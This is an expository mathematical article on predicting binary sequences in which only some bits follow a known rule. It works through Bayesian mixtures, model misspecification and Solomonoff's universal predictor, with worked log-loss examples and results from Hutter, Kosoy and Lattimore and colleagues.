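# Predicting binary sequences in which only some bits follow a known pattern

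## The sequence, the rule and the Bayesian mixture

Sequence prediction is the task of forecasting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols that came before it. Most of its theory concerns sequences that obey a single law at every position, whether the law is a computation or a chance process such as the toss of a biased coin. A less familiar case is one in which a law covers only some of the positions. An example is the binary sequence

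11 00 00 11 00 11 11 00 …

Counting from 1, every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no stated rule. A good predictor should become nearly certain of the even bits after a few dozen of them. For the odd bits, a forecast of one half may be the best possible. A person would learn this pattern quickly, but it is much less clear whether the standard mathematical method, which averages the forecasts of many probability models, would ever learn it.

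The literature uses two versions of the rule. In the repeat version, each even bit equals the odd bit before it, as above. In the zero version, every even bit is 0, so the same odd bits give 10 00 00 10 00 10 10 00. The two versions differ only in encoding, because replacing each even bit with 0 if it matches the bit before it and 1 if it differs turns a sequence that obeys the repeat version into one that obeys the zero version. In both versions, the even bits are the patterned bits and the odd bits are the free bits.

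The free bits can come from almost any source. They might be flips of a fair coin, or of a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten. They might be uncomputable, meaning that no program could print them. For example, the nth free bit could be 1 if the nth computer program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. In the most hostile case, an adversary reads each forecast before choosing the next free bit. The patterned bits are equally simple in all of these cases, but the free bits may still affect how well a predictor forecasts them.

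### Where the question came from

The problem dates from a 2004 book by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on universal methods of prediction and decision. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) later listed it in the repeat version, with a sequence that is "otherwise incomputable". Hutter remarked that every child would soon spot the pattern, but nobody knew whether Solomonoff's universal predictor, a mixture over every source that a computer can simulate, would do the same. In Hutter's rough rankings of 28 problems, it came sixteenth for importance and eleventh for difficulty. It was of interest because of a larger worry that complex but irrelevant input might stop a learner from using the simple part of its data.

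*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives online classification as a practical case of the question. In online classification, a learner receives an input, guesses its label, sees the correct label and moves on to the next input. If the inputs and labels are written as one sequence, x₁y₁x₂y₂x₃y₃…, the task becomes sequence prediction in which only the labels must be predicted. For example, each x might be an image of a character and each y the code for that character. A fairly simple rule plausibly maps images to labels, since people and computers both seem to find one. There is no comparable reason to expect that a simple, or even computable, process generates the sequence of images.

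The repeat version is a small classification task of this kind, in which the inputs are single bits and the correct label is the input itself. In the zero version the correct label is always 0. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the larger example of a classifier that separates black-and-white films from colour films. They say the classifier should be easy to learn, yet any realistic probability distribution over film files would be very complex, and it is not even clear what "realistic" would mean. The problem probably matters most because much ordinary learning is similar, with a simple rule for the labels but no simple distribution over the inputs.

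Vanessa Kosoy, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, used the example for a different purpose. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) started from the idea that a very complex environment may still have some simple features, which a forecast should capture. Kosoy proposed letting a hypothesis be incomplete, meaning that it is a set of distributions that all agree with a partial rule. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2018), presented the work as a way to predict environments at least as complex as the agent predicting them. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Diffractor and Vanessa extended the approach to agents that act, and illustrated it with the property that "every other bit is a 0".

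These sources number the bits differently, but the idea is the same throughout. Kosoy's paper counts positions from 0, so the patterned bits there are the odd-numbered ones. In a March 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy introduces the hypothesis that all the even bits are zero, then a few sentences later describes the odd bits as zero and the even bits as free. Kosoy's paper also cites Hutter's problem as number 4j, but it is 4g in Hutter's text of June 2009.

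### Complete models and their mixture

A complete model is a probability distribution over infinite sequences, written as a function μ that gives each finite string x the probability that the sequence starts with x. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states two conditions on μ: the empty string has probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x) for every string x. The model's forecast of a bit b after x is μ(xb)/μ(x). A complete model must therefore give a forecast for every position, including the free ones.

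For example, two complete models give the string 1100 different probabilities. The coin model treats every bit as a fair toss, so it gives 1100 the probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16. In the copy model, each bit at an odd position is a fair toss and the next bit repeats it, so 1100 has the probability 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4.

A Bayesian mixture combines a countable class of complete models μ₁, μ₂, … (countable meaning that one can list them, though the list may be infinite). Each model has a positive prior weight, and the weights w₁, w₂, … add up to at most 1. The mixture gives a string the weighted average

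ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

and it forecasts the next bit, as any complete model does, by the ratio ξ(xb)/ξ(x). With a prior weight of 1/2 on each of the two models, the mixture gives 1100 the probability 1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/32.

An equivalent calculation shows how the mixture learns. After each bit, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that bit, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The mixture's next forecast is the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by these posterior weights. After 1100, the copy model's posterior weight is (1/2 × 1/4) ÷ (5/32) = 4/5.

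| Position | Bit | Coin model's forecast of that bit | Copy model's forecast | Mixture's forecast | Copy model's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 |

In this example the weights change only at the even positions, because the two models assign the same probabilities to the free bits. Most models differ in the probabilities they assign to the free bits, so those bits change the weights too.

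The usual score for such forecasts is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A forecast of 1/2 loses one bit, and a forecast of 1 loses nothing if it is right. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss on a string is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole string. On 1100, the coin model loses 4 bits, the copy model loses 2, and the mixture loses log₂(32/5), or about 2.68.

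The mixture cannot do much worse than any model in its class, because the sum ξ(x) contains the term wᵢμᵢ(x) and no other term is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x). This property is called dominance. For the copy model on 1100, the inequality is 5/32 ≥ 1/2 × 1/4 = 4/32. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of model i by at most −log₂ wᵢ, which is one bit here. Sterkenburg stresses that this holds on every finite string, whatever produced it.

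Hutter sets each model's prior weight to 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that describes the model. (Self-delimiting means that no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1.) K depends on the programming language, though only up to an additive constant, so any particular value is an illustration. If the copy model had K = 6, its prior weight would be 1/64, and the mixture would give 1100 a probability of at least 1/64 × 1/4 = 1/256. The mixture's loss would then be at most 8 bits, compared with 2 bits for the copy model alone. The extra loss is at most K bits however long the sequence is, so the limit is lower for simpler models.

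A prediction problem is realizable if the true source of the data is one of the models in the class. If a fair coin picks the free bits and the repeat version holds, the copy model is the true source, and the sequence starts with 1100 one time in four. Suppose instead that a machine prints 1100 1100 1100 without end. The true probability of the opening 1100 is then 1, while the two models give it 1/16 and 1/4. Neither model is the true source, so the problem is unrealizable for this class. The machine's output still always follows the repeat rule, so the copy model predicts the repeated bits correctly.

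### What the standard guarantee needs

In the realizable case, where the true source μ is in the class, the mixture's forecasts converge to those of μ with μ-probability 1. Sterkenburg derives this central result from a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. When the copy model is true, the mixture's forecasts therefore approach 1/2 at the free positions and certainty at the patterned ones.

Dominance also implies that the next-bit forecasts converge. On every string, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of μ by at most −log₂ w, where w is the prior weight of μ. The same bound therefore holds for the expected excess when μ generates the sequence. Each position adds zero or more to this expected excess, because no forecast has a lower expected log loss than the true probability. Since the total is bounded, the amounts added must shrink towards zero, which can happen only if the mixture's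 forecast approaches that of μ.

The argument uses realizability in the averaging step. If something other than μ generated the data, the excess at a given position can be negative on average. The bound on the total still holds, because it holds on every string, but it does not rule out a mixture that predicts the free bits better than μ and keeps predicting the patterned bits worse.

Outside the realizable case, the mixture's behaviour varies a good deal. Brittany Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats the data as tosses of one coin with a uniform prior on its bias. After h heads in n tosses, the forecast of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If heads and tails strictly alternate, the forecast settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best forecast any coin model can give. If the data run one head,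 two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecast keeps swinging between roughly 1/3 and 2/3, and at the end of each run it favours the side that is about to stop appearing. On the zero version with fair free bits, Laplace's rule would drift towards a probability of 1/4 for a 1 at every position and would never learn the sequence's rule, because the class contains no model that treats odd and even positions differently.

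We cannot fix this by enlarging the class to contain every way the free bits could go, because no countable class is that large. Each infinite string of free bits has its own source, a machine that prints those bits and fills in the patterned ones, and there are uncountably many such strings. For any given mixture, one can construct a sequence whose source is missing from the class by adapting a diagonal argument that Sterkenburg traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. At each free position, the sequence takes a bit to which the mixture gives probability at most 1/2, and at each patterned position it follows the rule. After n pairs, the mixture has given the sequence a probability of at most 2^−n. If the class contained the machine that prints this sequence, with a prior weight of 1/64, say, dominance would keep that probability at 1/64 or more forever, but by the seventh pair it is at most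 1/128.

If the mixture is computable, the construction produces computable free bits for which the guarantee fails. If the class includes all computable models, the mixture is uncomputable and the guarantee still fails, but on a sequence that is also uncomputable.

The copy model permits any free bits, but that is not enough to cover these cases. It gives each infinite sequence probability 0, and a theorem that holds with probability 1 can fail on a set of sequences with total probability 0. The sequence at hand may be one of these exceptions, and an adversary who reads the forecasts can try to make it one. Averaging over more distributions does not help either, as Kosoy pointed out on AXRP, because the average is again a single distribution with definite forecasts for the free bits. Kosoy summarized the problem by saying that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low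 computational complexity".

A mixture can still learn the rule. The mixture of the coin and copy models does so whatever the free bits are, because after n pairs that obey the rule, it gives the copy model 2^n times the weight of the coin model. This result depends only on the two models assigning the same probabilities to the free bits, not on the realizability theorem.

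## How the free bits decide what a mixture learns

When models disagree about the free bits, as most do, those bits can shift weight away from a model that has the correct rule. Each bit adds one term to the logarithm of the ratio of two models' weights, and Bayes' rule treats terms from free and patterned positions the same way. A model can therefore lose weight relative to another at every patterned position and still gain overall if it predicts the free bits well enough.

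### A wrong model with good forecasts of the free bits

Suppose that every even bit is 0 and that 90% of the odd bits are 1. The mixture contains two models. Model A has the rule: it gives 0 a probability of 1 at every even position, and it treats each odd bit as a fair coin flip. Model B gives 1 a probability of 0.9 at every odd position, which matches the data, but it gives 0 a probability of only 0.75 at every even position. Their average log losses, in bits, are:

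| Model | Loss per free bit | Loss per patterned bit | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.469 | 0.415 | 0.884 |

B loses 0.152 bits on each free 1 and 3.322 bits on each free 0, for an average of 0.469 bits per free bit. It loses −log₂ 0.75, or 0.415 bits, on every patterned bit. Its total loss is still 0.116 bits per pair lower than A's.

Over ten typical pairs, the odds of B against A rise by a factor of 1.8 at each of the nine free 1s, fall by a factor of 5 at the single free 0, and fall by a quarter at each of the ten patterned 0s, for a net factor of about 2.2 in B's favour. After 1,000 pairs, the odds have grown by a factor of about 2^116. The mixture's probability of a 0 at the next even position is A's weight times 1 plus B's weight times 0.75. Because B now has nearly all the weight, this probability is almost exactly 0.75, even though all 1,000 earlier even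 positions held a 0.

A prior that favours A more only delays this. If A started with a million times the weight of B, B's weight would still catch up after about 172 pairs. The outcome depends on the share of 1s among the free bits. B gains on A if that share is above about 86%, but if it is lower, A gains on B and the same mixture learns the rule.

Statisticians call unrealizability misspecification. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews how the posterior behaves in this case. Under regularity conditions, it concentrates on the model closest to the true source in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra log loss from forecasting with the model instead of the source. More data reduce the prior's influence but generally do not remove the misspecification. If a coin with a 0.9 chance of landing on 1 produces the free bits, the true source loses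 0.469 bits per pair, so the divergence is 0.531 for A and 0.415 for B. The posterior therefore settles on B, which approximates the whole sequence better than A but predicts worse at every position that is predictable with certainty.

*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) extended such results to data with complex dependencies. Under the paper's conditions, a model's weight changes exponentially, at a rate equal to the smallest divergence rate in the class minus the model's own. For A, this rate is 0.415 − 0.531 = −0.116 bits per pair, which matches the direct calculation.

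The same trade can occur in ordinary statistics. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports simulations of regression (fitting a curve to noisy points) in which about half the data points were identical and very easy to predict. The Bayesian mixture gave those points a suitably narrow spread, which saved a lot of log loss. Its curve was wrong on the other half, but this added less log loss than the narrow spread had saved. Until about the hundredth data point, the mixture's total log loss was lower than that of the best single model, while its squared error was about three times as large. That mixture eventually recovered, but the mixture of A and B never does while 90% of the free bits are 1.

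### Free bits that keep the weights moving

The free bits can also stop the posterior from settling. When half of them are 1, B's overconfident predictions lose 1.737 bits per free bit, which brings its total loss to 2.152 bits per pair. A still loses 1 bit per pair, so B falls behind by 1.152 bits per pair, about ten times as fast as it gained before. Alternating blocks with 90% and 50% ones among the free bits can therefore keep reversing the odds, provided the blocks keep growing. In the table below, each block is four times as long as the previous block of its kind, and the two models start with equal weights.

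| Share of 1s among the free bits | Pairs in the block | B's lead over A at the end, in bits | Mixture's forecast of a patterned 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 116 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 200 | −114 | almost 1 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 349 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 800 | −572 | almost 1 |
| 90% | 16,000 | 1,283 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 3,200 | −2,403 | almost 1 |

The mixture appears to learn the rule in the second block, then loses it about a quarter of the way through the third. If the 1s come at regular intervals, its forecast is close to 0.75 for roughly 12,200 of the 19,200 pairs in the last two blocks. Later blocks repeat the cycle on a larger scale, so the mixture never becomes permanently reliable, even though every patterned bit is 0.

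Shalizi's theorems do not cover this sequence. They require each model's log-likelihood per symbol, measured relative to the true source, to approach a limit, but B's lead per pair keeps moving between about +0.06 and −0.10. In the 2021 interview on AXRP, Kosoy said that a Bayesian with a misspecified prior has no guarantees, except sometimes when the environment is ergodic, which Kosoy explained loosely as settling into a stationary distribution. The example with a constant 90% meets that condition, and its posterior converges, but to B, which is the wrong model for the patterned bits.

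B's lead can cross zero again and again even without blocks. If a coin that lands on 1 about 86.3% of the time produces the free bits, A and B lose the same amount on average, so B's lead is a random walk without drift. The 2014 regression paper illustrates this with two coin models, one with a 0.2 chance of a 1 and the other with 0.8, on data from a fair coin. The two models are equally wrong, but at any sample size n there is at least a 32% chance that one of them leads by more than √n/2 bits, which is 50 bits for 10,000 tosses.

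*Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, a post by cousin_it (2018) on the forum LessWrong, gives a still simpler case. One model has the rule that even bits are 0 and treats the odd bits as fair flips. The other is certain that the odd bits are 0 and treats the even bits as fair flips. The models start with equal weights, and the sequence consists entirely of 0s. Each odd bit doubles the odds of the second model and each even bit halves them again, so the first model's weight is 1/3 before every even bit and 1/2 after it. The mixture therefore always gives the next even bit a probability of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of being 0. The hypothesis "all even bits are 0" starts with probability 1/2 and matches all the data, but its probability never rises above 1/2. This contradicts cousin_it's earlier assumption that a hypothesis with positive prior probability must approach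 certainty if the data keep matching it.

### A limit on the damage

Dominance limits how much of this can happen. Let w be the prior weight of model A. On any sequence that obeys the rule, A gives the first n pairs a probability of 2^−n, because it loses one bit at each free position and nothing elsewhere. The mixture's total loss is therefore at most log₂(1/w) + n, whatever other models the class contains. If Fₙ is the mixture's loss on the first n free bits and Pₙ its loss on the first n patterned bits, then

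Pₙ ≤ log₂(1/w) + (n − Fₙ).

n − Fₙ is how many bits the mixture saves on the free bits compared with guessing by a fair coin. Its loss on the patterned bits can exceed that saving by at most a constant. In the example with 90% ones, the mixture saves 0.531 bits per pair in the long run and loses 0.415 on the patterned bits. In cousin_it's example, the mixture assigns probability 3/4 to each free bit, saving 0.585 bits per pair, and 2/3 to each patterned bit, losing the same amount, so the bound can be tight, apart from the constant.

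If a fair coin produces the free bits, the expected saving is never positive, because any forecast of a fair flip has an expected loss of at least one bit. The expected loss on all the patterned bits, over the infinite sequence, is then at most log₂(1/w), which is 6 bits if w is 1/64. Each patterned position where the mixture gives the correct bit less than an even chance adds more than 1 bit of loss, so the expected number of such positions is below 6. A lucky run of flips could make the saving positive for a while, but the chance that it ever reaches k bits is at most 2^−k. With w = 1/64, the probability that the patterned loss ever exceeds 6 + 10 = 16 bits is therefore at most 2^−10, which is less than one in a thousand.

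Since A is the true source here, the standard convergence theorem already covers this case. The bound adds more when an adversary picks the free bits. Suppose the adversary always picks the bit to which the mixture gives the lower probability, which produces the diagonal sequence described earlier. Each free bit then adds at least one bit to the mixture's loss, so Fₙ is at least n, and Pₙ can never exceed log₂(1/w). The guarantee for the whole sequence fails as badly as it can, but the total loss on the patterned bits is still at most 6 bits, and this time that limit is certain.

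An adversary who wants to spoil the patterned forecasts has to supply free bits that the mixture predicts well. Against A and B, printing a 1 at every odd position is enough. B then loses 0.567 bits per pair and A loses 1, so the mixture keeps giving a patterned 0 a probability near 0.75. I think the most useful distinction is between free bits that no model can predict, which do no lasting harm to a mixture containing A, and free bits that the mixture can partly predict, which may do a lot.

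The bound also limits the long-run average loss. Log loss cannot be negative, so the saving is at most one bit per pair, and the average loss per patterned bit cannot stay above one bit. Individual forecasts can be much worse. Scott Garrabrant, commenting on cousin_it's post, described a model that predicts every free bit correctly and with certainty, gains weight from this, and then loses some of that weight through a bad forecast of a patterned bit. Such a model gains 4 bits on A over four pairs. It loses 3.32 bits by giving the correct bit a probability of only 0.1, so it can do this at every fourth patterned position and still gain on A, provided that it is right at the other three. Once the model has most of the weight, the mixture will always give a probability of about 0.9 to the wrong bit at every fourth patterned position.

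The same derivation works with any rule-following model in place of A. If such a model R has weight v and a loss of Gₙ on the first n free bits, then Pₙ is at most log₂(1/v) + (Gₙ − Fₙ). The mixture's loss on the patterned bits can therefore grow without limit only if it forecasts the free bits better than every rule-following model in its class, by a margin that also grows without limit.

### Are irregular free bits the problem?

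In the 2022 AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained why one should not simply average over a convex set of distributions. Kosoy claimed that if one of your hypotheses about the even bits is correct but none captures the odd bits, Bayesian updating fails to converge to correct beliefs even about the even bits. They were discussing an example from the host, Daniel Filan, in which the prior treats the odd bits as fair coin flips when only a third of them are 1.

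The calculation with A and B shows that this can happen, but it doesn't always happen when the prior has no correct model of the odd bits. If every model in Filan's example treats the odd bits as fair flips, the free bits never change the weights, and the mixture learns the rule. Adding a model with the correct frequency of one third and the wrong rule could do only a little harm. Such a model saves 0.082 bits per free bit, so to keep up with A it must give the patterned bits a geometric mean probability of at least 0.945.

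Kosoy's claim fits better if the class has no model like A. Suppose that a fair coin produces the free bits, and that the only rule-following model gives 1 a probability of 0.9 at odd positions. That model loses 1.737 bits per pair. A rival that treats odd bits as fair flips, and gives patterned 0s a probability of 0.75, loses only 1.415. The mixture settles on the rival and fails to learn the rule, even though the free bits are purely random. Random free bits can therefore do harm unless the class contains a model that combines the rule with fair flips, or with something close to them.

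In a 2021 forum discussion of Kosoy's first interview, *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, one participant was at first too optimistic about Solomonoff's predictor and then too pessimistic. The participant first argued that the predictor should have no trouble when the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are random. A program that writes 0s at the even positions and copies a stored list into the odd ones is shorter than a program that stores the entire string, so it gets more weight. Another participant disagreed, and the first eventually withdrew the argument, reasoning that any program that prints the random bits has to store the list, and that a program that stops following the rule when the list runs out is hardly longer than one that continues to follow it.

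For random free bits, I think the original conclusion was right and the objector conceded too much. The argument compared only programs that print a definite string, but Solomonoff's mixture also includes every computable probability model, including A, which stores no list. By the bound, the expected loss on the patterned bits is at most log₂(1/w), where w is the weight of A in that mixture. This is a fixed number because A is simple to describe.

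The bound is less useful when the free bits record which programs halt, an example that also came up in the forum discussion. These bits are uncomputable but far from random. As the objector noted, a short program can run each of the others for 10^10 steps, print 1 if it has halted, and correct the exceptions from a stored list. A mixture that contains such programs can greatly reduce its loss on the free bits, so the bound places no fixed limit on its loss at the patterned positions. Uncomputable free bits may therefore be a harder case than random ones, though both are called "unpredictable".

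### Writing the rule into every model

A Bayesian could reply that the class in the example with A and B was badly chosen, and should have included a model B′ with B's forecasts of the free bits and A's forecasts of the patterned ones. B′ loses 0.469 bits per pair, compared with 0.884 for B and 1 for A, so after 1,000 pairs its total loss is 415 bits less than B's and 531 less than A's. The mixture then becomes almost certain of the patterned bits.

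The general fix is to add such a copy for every model in the class, with the same forecasts at the free positions and certainty at the patterned ones. Each model and its copy can share the original prior weight equally. The two always give the free bits the same probability, so only the patterned bits change the odds between them. Those odds shift toward the copy whenever the original model gives the correct patterned bit a probability below 1.

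This solves the problem completely for a finite class. Let D be the weight of an original model relative to its copy, which equals the probability that the original has given to all the patterned bits so far. If the original gives a probability of ε to the wrong bit at the next patterned position, it contributes at most D × ε to the mixture's error. D then falls by exactly D × ε when the correct bit arrives. Since D starts at 1 and can't fall below 0, these contributions add up to at most 1 over the whole infinite sequence. With N original models, the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong patterned bits therefore add up to at most N, whatever the free bits are.

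An infinite class may always contain models that have yet to make their errors. For example, number the models 1, 2, 3 and so on, with prior weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each split equally between the model and its copy. Model k stores the first 10k free bits of the actual sequence, forecasts them with certainty, and treats later ones as fair coin flips. It follows the rule until the patterned bit of pair 10k, where it forecasts the wrong bit with certainty. By that pair, errors have already ruled out the models numbered below k, and their copies have each incurred at least ten bits of loss on free bits they did not store. All the models and copies from k upwards have made perfect forecasts so far. Model k itself has about a quarter of the total weight, so the mixture gives the wrong bit a probability of about 1/4. This happens at every tenth patterned position, indefinitely.

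Every model in this example has its copy, and every model is computable because it stores only a finite list. The errors arise because the prior penalizes longer lists too little. Model k + 1 stores ten more free bits than model k, which reduces its loss by ten bits, but its prior weight is only half as large. If each stored bit halved the prior weight, storing a list would give no net advantage over treating those bits as fair flips, and the errors would fade. Whether the repair works for an infinite class therefore depends on the prior weights as well as the models.

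Garrabrant argued that if Solomonoff's mixture does learn rules of this kind, it is because of the hypotheses it contains, not the Bayesian way of combining them. The mixture already includes a rule-following copy of each computable model, because writing a computable rule into a program gives another program. Adding a single uncomputable hypothesis that predicts the free bits perfectly, without adding its rule-following copy, can spoil the result. cousin_it gave a version that works against any prior P. In this version, the sequence's even bits are all 1, and each odd bit is the value that P considers less likely. A hypothesis H predicts those odd bits with certainty but treats the even bits as fair coin flips. On this sequence, an equal mixture of P and H never assigns a probability above 2/3 to the next even bit being 1, however well P does alone. The odd bits are harmless to P alone,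 for the reason given above, but they become harmful once the mixture includes a hypothesis that can predict them.

The repair also requires the designer to know the rule, or at least to list every rule that might hold and write each one into every model. This is easy in the example, where the rule is obvious, but a learner is useful mainly when nobody has supplied the rule in advance.

Jewson reviews other remedies for misspecification. A popular one raises each likelihood to a power below 1, so that the posterior responds more slowly to the data. With a power of 1/2, B would lead A by 58 bits after 1,000 pairs instead of 116, and the mixture would still settle on B. A more promising remedy replaces the likelihood of the whole data set with a loss that measures only what matters for the task. If the weights depend only on log loss at the patterned positions, A gains 0.415 bits per pair on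 B and soon dominates. This is easy in online classification, where the label positions are given, but it does not help a learner that has not yet identified which positions follow a rule.

*On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* (Ryabko, 2019) describes a more drastic failure of Bayesian mixtures, which only partly resembles this one. It constructs a class of models for which every Bayesian mixture has regret (extra log loss compared with the best model in the class) that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, although another predictor keeps regret sublinear. The symbols are 0, 1 and 2. For each sequence of 0s and 1s in which the share of 1s approaches, say, 10%, the class has a model that forecasts like a coin with that bias while the data match its sequence, and predicts only 2s after the first mismatch. Each model loses 0.469 bits per symbol on its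 own sequence. A Bayesian mixture must spread its prior over uncountably many such models, so on some sequences it loses about another 0.469 bits per symbol, in effect to identify the right model. A plain biased coin avoids this extra loss. Ryabko notes that dominance rules out such regret in a countable class. The mixture of A and B has no such regret, and on the sequence with 90% ones its total loss over 1,000 pairs is 116 bits lower than A's. It fails only at the patterned positions, and a score for the whole sequence does not reveal this. Ryabko advises enlarging the class until it includes the true source, treating whatever is unknown as an arbitrary sequence, for which fair coin flips are a good model. Here that means including A, which secures the best possible worst-case average loss of one bit per pair. The mixture of A and B meets that standard but still never learns that the even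 bits are 0.

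## Solomonoff's universal predictor on the patterned bits

The mixture of models A and B failed because its class was too small. Solomonoff's universal predictor, usually written M, should not have that problem because it averages over everything a computer can simulate, including A, B and the rule-following copy of each. But M is an infinite mixture, and an infinite mixture can contain all these copies and still go wrong indefinitely. Hutter asked whether M goes wrong in this way.

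Lattimore and colleagues showed in 2011 that whether M learns to predict the patterned bits depends on rescaling its probabilities, which most earlier work had treated as a technical convenience. M's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. If they are rescaled at each step to add up to 1, the predictor learns the rule on every sequence that obeys it. Without the rescaling, on some of these sequences it never becomes certain of the patterned bits.

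### Programs that stop printing

The obvious class for a universal mixture is the computable distributions, those whose probabilities a program can calculate to any accuracy. There are countably many of them, but no program can list them all. Sterkenburg compares this to the case of computable functions that always return an answer. Given any computable list of these functions, one can construct another such function that is not on the list. Also admitting programs that may fail to return an answer avoids this obstacle, because a program can list the larger class.

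Solomonoff's predictor for sequences can be defined using monotone machines, which read a stream of input bits and write a stream of output bits that they can never erase. A universal monotone machine can imitate all the others. If its input consists of fair coin flips, M(x) is the probability that its output starts with x. The flips produce any particular 10-bit program with probability 1/1024 and any particular 20-bit program with probability about one in a million, so short programs contribute the most to M(x).

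Some programs print 1100 and then either halt or run forever without printing anything else. These programs count towards M(1100) but not towards M(11000) or M(11001). Such programs exist for every string x, so M(x) is always greater than M(x0) + M(x1). A function is called a semimeasure if it gives the empty string a probability of at most 1 and gives every string x at least as much probability as x0 and x1 combined. We cannot simply remove the programs that stop printing, because we have no way to determine which programs define proper probability distributions, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out.

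No program can calculate M(x) exactly, but one can approximate it from below by running all the others in parallel and adding up the weights of those whose output has been found to start with x. The estimate never falls and tends to M(x), although we never know how far below M(x) it still is. Functions that can be approximated in this way are called lower semicomputable. M is also a mixture, a weighted average over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) showed in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that universal machines and universal mixtures define exactly the same class of functions. M therefore has the dominance property.

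The rescaled version, normalised M, forecasts a bit b after the string x with probability

M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Suppose M gives the right bit probability 0.2 and the wrong bit 0.002. The remaining 0.798 belongs to programs that print nothing more.

| What comes next | M | Normalised M |
|---|---|---|
| The right bit | 0.2 | 0.990 |
| The wrong bit | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| No further bit | 0.798 | 0 |

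Rescaling lowers the log loss from 2.32 bits to 0.014 but leaves the odds between the two bits at 100 to 1, so it never changes which bit is more likely. Since the divisor is never larger than M(x), normalised M gives every string at least as much probability as M does, and so keeps the dominance property. It is also no harder to use. Lattimore and colleagues note that a program can only approximate the next-bit forecasts in both versions, without ever knowing how accurate the current approximation is. There are other ways to normalise M, but Solomonoff used and defended this one.

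*Value Under Ignorance* describes two ways to interpret the missing probability, either as the chance that the sequence ends or as a defect of the predictor. Sterkenburg doubts the first, because one could encode a possible ending in the binary sequence like any other event. The sequences considered here never end, so a forecast of 0.798 for "no further bit" is an error.

On a computable sequence, this error shrinks to zero. The program that prints the sequence is part of the mixture, so M's total log loss is bounded, and any probability given to "no further bit" adds to that loss. The same is true, with probability 1, of data from any computable distribution. This explains why the choice of version had made so little difference, and why Lattimore and colleagues called the result for selected bits unanticipated.

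### A sequence on which M never becomes certain

The negative result, Theorem 12 of the 2011 paper, is that some infinite sequence obeys the repeat rule at every even position, yet M's probability for the repeated bit does not tend to 1. The proof builds the sequence from finite strings after which M gives almost no probability to any further bit.

An algorithm can construct one such string, z, using a threshold of 2^−n for some chosen number n. It starts with z empty and approximates M from below. Whenever its estimate for z0 or z1 rises above the threshold, it appends the other bit to z. In an invented example with n = 3, the threshold is 1/8. The estimate for the string 0 passes 1/8, so z becomes 1. Then the estimate for 11 passes 1/8, so z becomes 10. If M(100) is 0.03 and M(101) is 0.02, neither estimate will ever pass 1/8, so z stays at 10. The string always stops growing eventually,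 because each new bit avoids a continuation that holds more than 2^−n of the probability, which can happen fewer than 2^n times.

At that point M(z0) + M(z1) is at most 2 × 2^−n. M(z) is much larger because a short program prints z. The program only has to contain n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits. It runs the search, prints each bit as it is added, and after the last one waits forever for another estimate to pass the threshold. So only a fraction of roughly 2^(1 − n + K(n)) of M(z) continues to a next bit. For n = 30, ignoring constant factors, this is about 2^−19, or one in half a million.

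Lattimore and colleagues then join infinitely many of these strings, z¹z²z³…, into one sequence. The earlier strings have only a limited effect on M's forecast after a later one, because placing a fixed string x in front of y changes M's probability only by a factor whose limits depend on x alone. M(xy) cannot be too small compared with M(y), because a program can print x and then run any program for y. It also cannot be too large, because a program can run any program for xy and delete x from the output. When they choose the kth string, everything before it is fixed, so they can take n large enough to outweigh the factor and bring M's total probability for a next bit, at the end of that string, down to a constant times 2^−k.

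The sequence so far follows no rule, but doubling every bit makes it obey the repeat rule, so that 10 becomes 1100. The programs that stop must now stop between the two copies of a bit, because stopping after the second copy would spoil only the forecast of a free bit. The proof therefore converts each program into one that prints the first copy of a bit at once but holds back the second until the original program produces its next bit. If the original prints 10 and stops, the converted program prints 110 and stops, just before the patterned bit.

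The conversion adds a fixed number of bits to each program, so the stopped programs keep at least a fixed fraction of their weight. M's probability for the doubled string is at most a constant times its probability for the original, because a program can delete the second copies. In the original sequence, the share of probability lost at the ends of the strings z¹, z², … approaches 1. In the doubled sequence, the share lost just before the corresponding patterned bits is therefore at least some constant c > 0. M's probability for the repeated bit is at most 1 − c infinitely often, so it cannot tend to 1.

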